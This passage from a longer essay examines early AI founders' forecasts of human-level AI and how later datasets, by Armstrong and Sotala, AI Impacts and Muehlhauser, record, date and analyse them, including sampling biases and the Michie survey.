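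Kurzweil opens *Turing's Prophecy* with a longer quotation from Fredkin, who names "three events of equal importance": the creation of the universe, the appearance of life and that of artificial intelligence. Fredkin adds that people already accept that machines dig ditches better than they do, and that intellectuals now face their own "steam hammer" but need not feel threatened. Kurzweil does not say there when or where Fredkin said this, so crediting the quotation to McCorduck's book is unsafe.

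None of these remarks is a dated forecast. Fredkin was certain about how much the machines would matter but did not say when they would come. Newell had talked to McCorduck in the same way about machines leaving people little to do, and she felt as they did. "We didn't know when, but AI would inevitably come," she writes of herself and the researchers at the time of the lunch with McCarthy, adding that success was "very far off". Because these claims had no deadline, they should not be counted as failed short-term forecasts, or as well-timed ones if the machines arrive.

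### Hillis and the mood at MIT

The interviews took place in 1974 and 1975, a difficult time to collect forecasts. Muehlhauser says excitement about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and found that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a few decades away. Some histories begin the first "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest, around 1973, when the American defence research agency cut its spending on AI and the mathematician James Lighthill wrote the report that led Britain to withdraw most of its support.

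The 2004 edition of *Machines Who Think* includes a recollection by the computer designer Danny Hillis that places the loss of confidence later, at least at MIT. He recalled visiting the AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974 and finding the field in "explosive growth". General-purpose intelligence did not seem far off. By the time he began graduate work there, that confidence had faded. Programs that had looked like first steps had not led to further progress, and the new methods did not seem to work on larger problems.

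Hillis was looking back, and he describes how the laboratory struck him as a newcomer of about eighteen, not what Minsky or Papert expected. But his recollection agrees with Nilsson, who counts the years from roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom times because money for practical applications kept arriving. Funding and hopes for general intelligence could change independently. Crevier thought that the older researchers realised only gradually, during the 1970s, that their schedule had been far too optimistic, and Hillis seems to have reached the laboratory while that was happening.

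### Where the forecasts stand now

The dated forecasts of general intelligence failed. Minsky predicted it within a generation, which ended in the 1990s. Good's predicted dates of 1978 and 1994 also passed, as did the fifteen years supposedly predicted by the other researchers Darrach cited. If McCarthy did predict in 1963 that he would need a decade, he was wrong too. Only his forecast of five to 500 years could still prove correct.

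McCorduck later offered one explanation in a 1983 book with Edward Feigenbaum, quoted by Muehlhauser. She wrote that the young researchers had believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior". She and Feigenbaum pointed out that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and that many brilliant people play chess badly. Deep Blue's victory confirmed their point, because the machine had no general intelligence.

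In 2012, Kurzweil forecast human-level AI by around 2029, a date that has not yet passed. McCorduck reports that he sometimes admits he could be off by a few decades but insists the outcome will be the same. His forecast is therefore partly a claim of inevitability, like McCorduck's own, and missing the 2029 date would not disprove that part.

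## How do forecast datasets treat the founders' predictions, and what do they show?

We can learn little about a whole field from one failed forecast, so researchers have collected many and looked for patterns. The best-known collection dates from 2012 and was funded by the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered every AI prediction they could find and kept 257, made from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. Many of the others had no date, because the definition of a prediction was broad enough to include the argument that computers cannot think without bodies.

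Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) analysed the 95 dated forecasts. Later writers who say that experts always put AI about twenty years away usually rely on this analysis.

### Does the collection draw on McCorduck?

The published papers give little support for the claim that the collection draws on *Machines Who Think*. People sometimes make this claim, and one would expect it to be true because McCorduck had taped so many of the founders. But the 2012 paper does not list her book among its references. For the view that AI is "just around the corner", it directly cites Darrach's *Life* article, the source of the forecast that Minsky denied making.

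*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) lists the 2004 edition of McCorduck's book, but cites it only for Dreyfus's later claim that he had never called AI's achievements impossible. The paper also cites Darrach's article again, with no warning, although McCorduck's book disputes it.

According to the 2014 paper, Wang and Potter searched "the online literature", which is not the first place to look for interviews in a printed book. They may still have picked up a forecast from a web page that quoted McCorduck. The papers do not give a source for each forecast, so only the spreadsheet behind them could show whether any row cites her. Armstrong acknowledges in *AI timeline prediction data* that Muehlhauser helped to commission the collection. Muehlhauser later warned that much of the dataset was compiled without access to primary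 sources, and that he had often found discrepancies between primary and secondary sources on this subject.

### Turning a forecast into a single year

Forecasters rarely name one year. To compare their forecasts, Armstrong gave each one a median date, a single year for the arrival of human-level AI. If someone had named a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year. If someone had given a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down. He counted a survey of experts as one entry and used the median expert's date. If someone had forecast only slightly subhuman or superhuman AI, he used the date for that.

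The midpoint rule works well enough for a narrow range. "Three to eight years" from 1970 means 1973 to 1978. The midpoint, 1975.5, rounds down to 1975, which is at most three years from any date in the range.

McCarthy's 1977 forecast of "five to 500 years", by contrast, runs from 1982 to 2477. The rule takes the midpoint, 2229, a date McCarthy never named and probably never had in mind. In multiples, the middle of his range is fifty years, which is ten times five and a tenth of 500, and the date becomes 2027. The choice between two reasonable averages thus moves his forecast by two centuries. Good had stated a range in multiples as early as 1959, when he guessed twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly thirteen to thirty years. For a range that narrow, the two averages differ by less than two years.

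The 2229 example is hypothetical. In *AI timeline predictions*, a 2012 post on the website LessWrong, Armstrong reports that he found no forecast from before the 1990s that looked more than fifty years ahead, so McCarthy's remark cannot be in the data with that date.

The word "within" is a more common difficulty in the founders' forecasts. Armstrong had to decide whether a phrase like "within thirty years" meant a range starting at the time of the forecast or an end date. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work "within twenty years". Read as an end date, this gives 1980; read as a range, it gives the midpoint, 1970. Minsky's "within a generation" poses the same problem. Armstrong read extracts from the original papers to settle such cases, and he published the data with and without his own dates so that others could try dating the forecasts themselves. He also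 kept in the data his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, classed as non-expert, though he no longer stood by it.

### Twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 of the 95 forecasts as expert and 33 as non-expert. Horizons of 16 to 25 years appeared in 21 of the expert forecasts (34 per cent) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39 per cent). The two groups' forecasts were also about equally scattered, with a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, excluding dates after 2100.

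Some forecasts from the founders' circle fit the twenty-year pattern closely. Simon's 1960 forecast had a horizon of twenty years, if 1980 was its end date. Good's forecasts from 1959, 1962 and 1970 had horizons of about 20, 16 and 24 years. One cynical explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will check the forecast until the forecaster has retired.

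Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival theory, the Maes-Garreau law, which says that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. The law therefore failed, although Minsky's "within our lifetime" seems to fit it.

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts before they looked at the data. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they get quick feedback on their mistakes, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever received any. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", work that will succeed with enough effort, from "insight", which needs a new idea. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take. As an example of a problem needing insight, they gave the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians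 had still not settled in 2012, and asked how anyone could estimate when it would be solved. McCarthy had drawn much the same distinction when he said that AI needed the Einsteins before the Manhattan Project.

Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster of expert forecasts 16 to 25 years out "weak evidence" that experts prefer such dates. Nearly two-thirds of the expert forecasts in their collection fell outside that window. Later writers have overstated the pattern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that "early expert surveys" persistently put human-level AI about two decades away, "regardless of when asked", but the collection consists mostly of public statements.

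### The problem with failed forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala also made a comparison that bears directly on the founders, between the whole collection and the fifteen forecasts whose deadlines had already passed. Most of the fifteen dated from before the AI winter of the eighties and nineties. Their horizons were spread in much the same way as those of the whole collection, so Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes as their predecessors.

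AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, rejects this inference in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* because, by any given date, short forecasts have had more chance to fail than long ones. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people forecast when AI would arrive, one saying in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. The mix of forecasts would be the same each time. If AI had not arrived by 2005, the ten-year and twenty-year forecasts from 1980 and the ten-year forecast from 1990 would have failed, but none of the thirty-year forecasts would have failed yet. Most of the failed forecasts would be ten-year ones, even though people had made thirty-year forecasts just as often.

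If forecasting habits had stayed the same, the failed forecasts should have had shorter horizons than the whole collection. The two sets had similar-looking horizons, so the later forecasts must have differed from the earlier ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded. The bias would be small if the forecasts had come in batches a century apart, but the typical horizon and the gap between early and late forecasts were both about twenty years.

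The conclusion could still be true, even though the objection defeats the argument for it. AI Impacts directly compared forecasts made before and after 2000 and found that both groups expected AI after fairly similar lengths of time. The share of forecasters who expected AI within any given number of years differed between the groups by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. However, most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another, so the comparison provides little evidence about the founders.

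### The AI Impacts revision

*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the version of the collection that AI Impacts published in 2015. AI Impacts removed duplicates, summaries of large surveys, entries that were not about general AI and some data that seemed to have been gathered in a biased way. It also removed repeated forecasts by the same person less than ten years apart, and added a few forecasts that Wang and Potter had missed. This left 65 entries. The median of Armstrong's median dates stayed at 2030, and their mean rose from 2040 to 2046.

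Minsky's statements of 1961 and 1967 and the disputed one of 1970 all fall within nine years, so removing repeats should leave at most one of them.

AI Impacts also replaced the single median date with two dates. The first is the earliest year by which a forecaster implies that AI is more likely than not to exist. The second is the latest year at which the forecaster implies that it is still less likely than not. A forecast that AI will come in about 2045 gives 2045 for both dates, while a forecast only that it will not be here by 2080 gives just the second. Simon's "within twenty years" would give 1980 for the first date, with no need to decide whether it was a range. McCarthy's range could give 2477 and 1982, which at least preserves his uncertainty.

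This method can also mislead: if someone says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000, the coding records 3000, although the speaker may expect it much sooner. The first set of dates had a median of 2037 and the second a median of 2033, both slightly later than Armstrong's 2030.

The revised data show that the earliest forecasters were unusually optimistic. The median horizon was thirty years, and all six forecasts from before 1980 had shorter horizons. If the six were independent and each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would do so is 1 in 64 (about 1.6 per cent).

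The forecasts were probably not independent, though. The founders knew one another and talked about the future of their field, and Minsky said in 1961 that he believed Simon shared his optimism. People who influence one another are more likely to err in the same direction, so six short forecasts are weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. Six is also a tiny sample. If the *Life* quotation were one of the six and AI Impacts removed it, the chance would double to 1 in 32. Removing it would hardly affect Armstrong and Sotala's main result, since 21 out of 61 expert forecasts is still 34 per cent.

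### Whose forecasts are in the collection?

Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts by who made them. He counted five by the earliest AI scientists, all from before 1971, and 18 by a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s. Another 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser put the remainder at 29, which would bring the total to 75. The correct number is probably 19, because he says the first three groups make up about 70 per cent of the collection, and their 46 forecasts are 71 per cent of 65. He may have written a percentage where he meant a count, since 19 is 29 per cent of 65.

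Fewer than one forecast in twelve comes from the founders' generation, so the dataset mainly records what people said decades later. Muehlhauser thinks even the later forecasts may be a biased sample. MIRI created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of the 1990s futurists co-founded MIRI. He suspects that searchers who knew the machine-learning community better would have found a rather different set. In his own reading, he found several suitable forecasts that were missing from the dataset.

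The collection also leaves out most of the early sceptics, because they gave no dates. They often called AI impossible, and Armstrong points out that such a claim has no date and so does not appear on his graphs. Others expected slow progress without saying how slow. Claude Shannon, who had been at Dartmouth and whom McCorduck interviewed, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future" and might never arise. Muehlhauser thinks Shannon's expectations were reasonable in hindsight.

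A survey is the best check on this bias because it also reaches people who would not otherwise have announced a date. In the 1972 survey that Donald Michie reported, 42 per cent of the computer scientists expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years, and 32 per cent expected it to take between twenty and fifty. Muehlhauser reports 67 respondents, while AI Impacts reports 63.

The median answer in Michie's survey was fifty years, whereas all six early public forecasts were under thirty. AI Impacts compared the survey with ten others conducted since 2005 and found that only two had a later median. It cautions that Michie seems to have offered no choices between twenty and fifty years, so the true median could have been lower. The survey also came after several years of disappointment, and the same people might have given earlier dates in 1960. Even so, by 1972 most of the boldest founders'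 colleagues did not share their optimism.

Armstrong's rules would have hidden this disagreement by reducing the whole survey to one entry dated 2022, with the same weight as a single remark by Minsky. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts who choose to publish forecasts may differ from the mainstream of their field, and they cite Michie's survey as the only evidence.

### The quotations in recent lists

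Collections from 2025 and 2026 still quote the founders, usually as a warning about overconfidence. They often use Simon's sentence about "any work". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) dates it to 1960, while Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity* (2026) dates it to 1965, the year of the reprint.

Boys Who Cried AI, a website with 34 past and pending forecasts, lists the *Life* quotation as a failed forecast with a deadline of 1978, the end of the predicted range. Its page on the forecast cites an interview in *Life* but does not mention that Minsky denied saying the words. The site also lists his 1967 forecast, so it attributes two failures to him, only one of which is based on his own writing.

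Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, a list of 29 failed forecasts from August 2026, is more careful. It notes that Minsky "later disputed" the magazine quotation, though he seems to have objected at once. The list allows only one forecast per person, and Minsky's 1967 prediction would have been a safer choice than that quotation.
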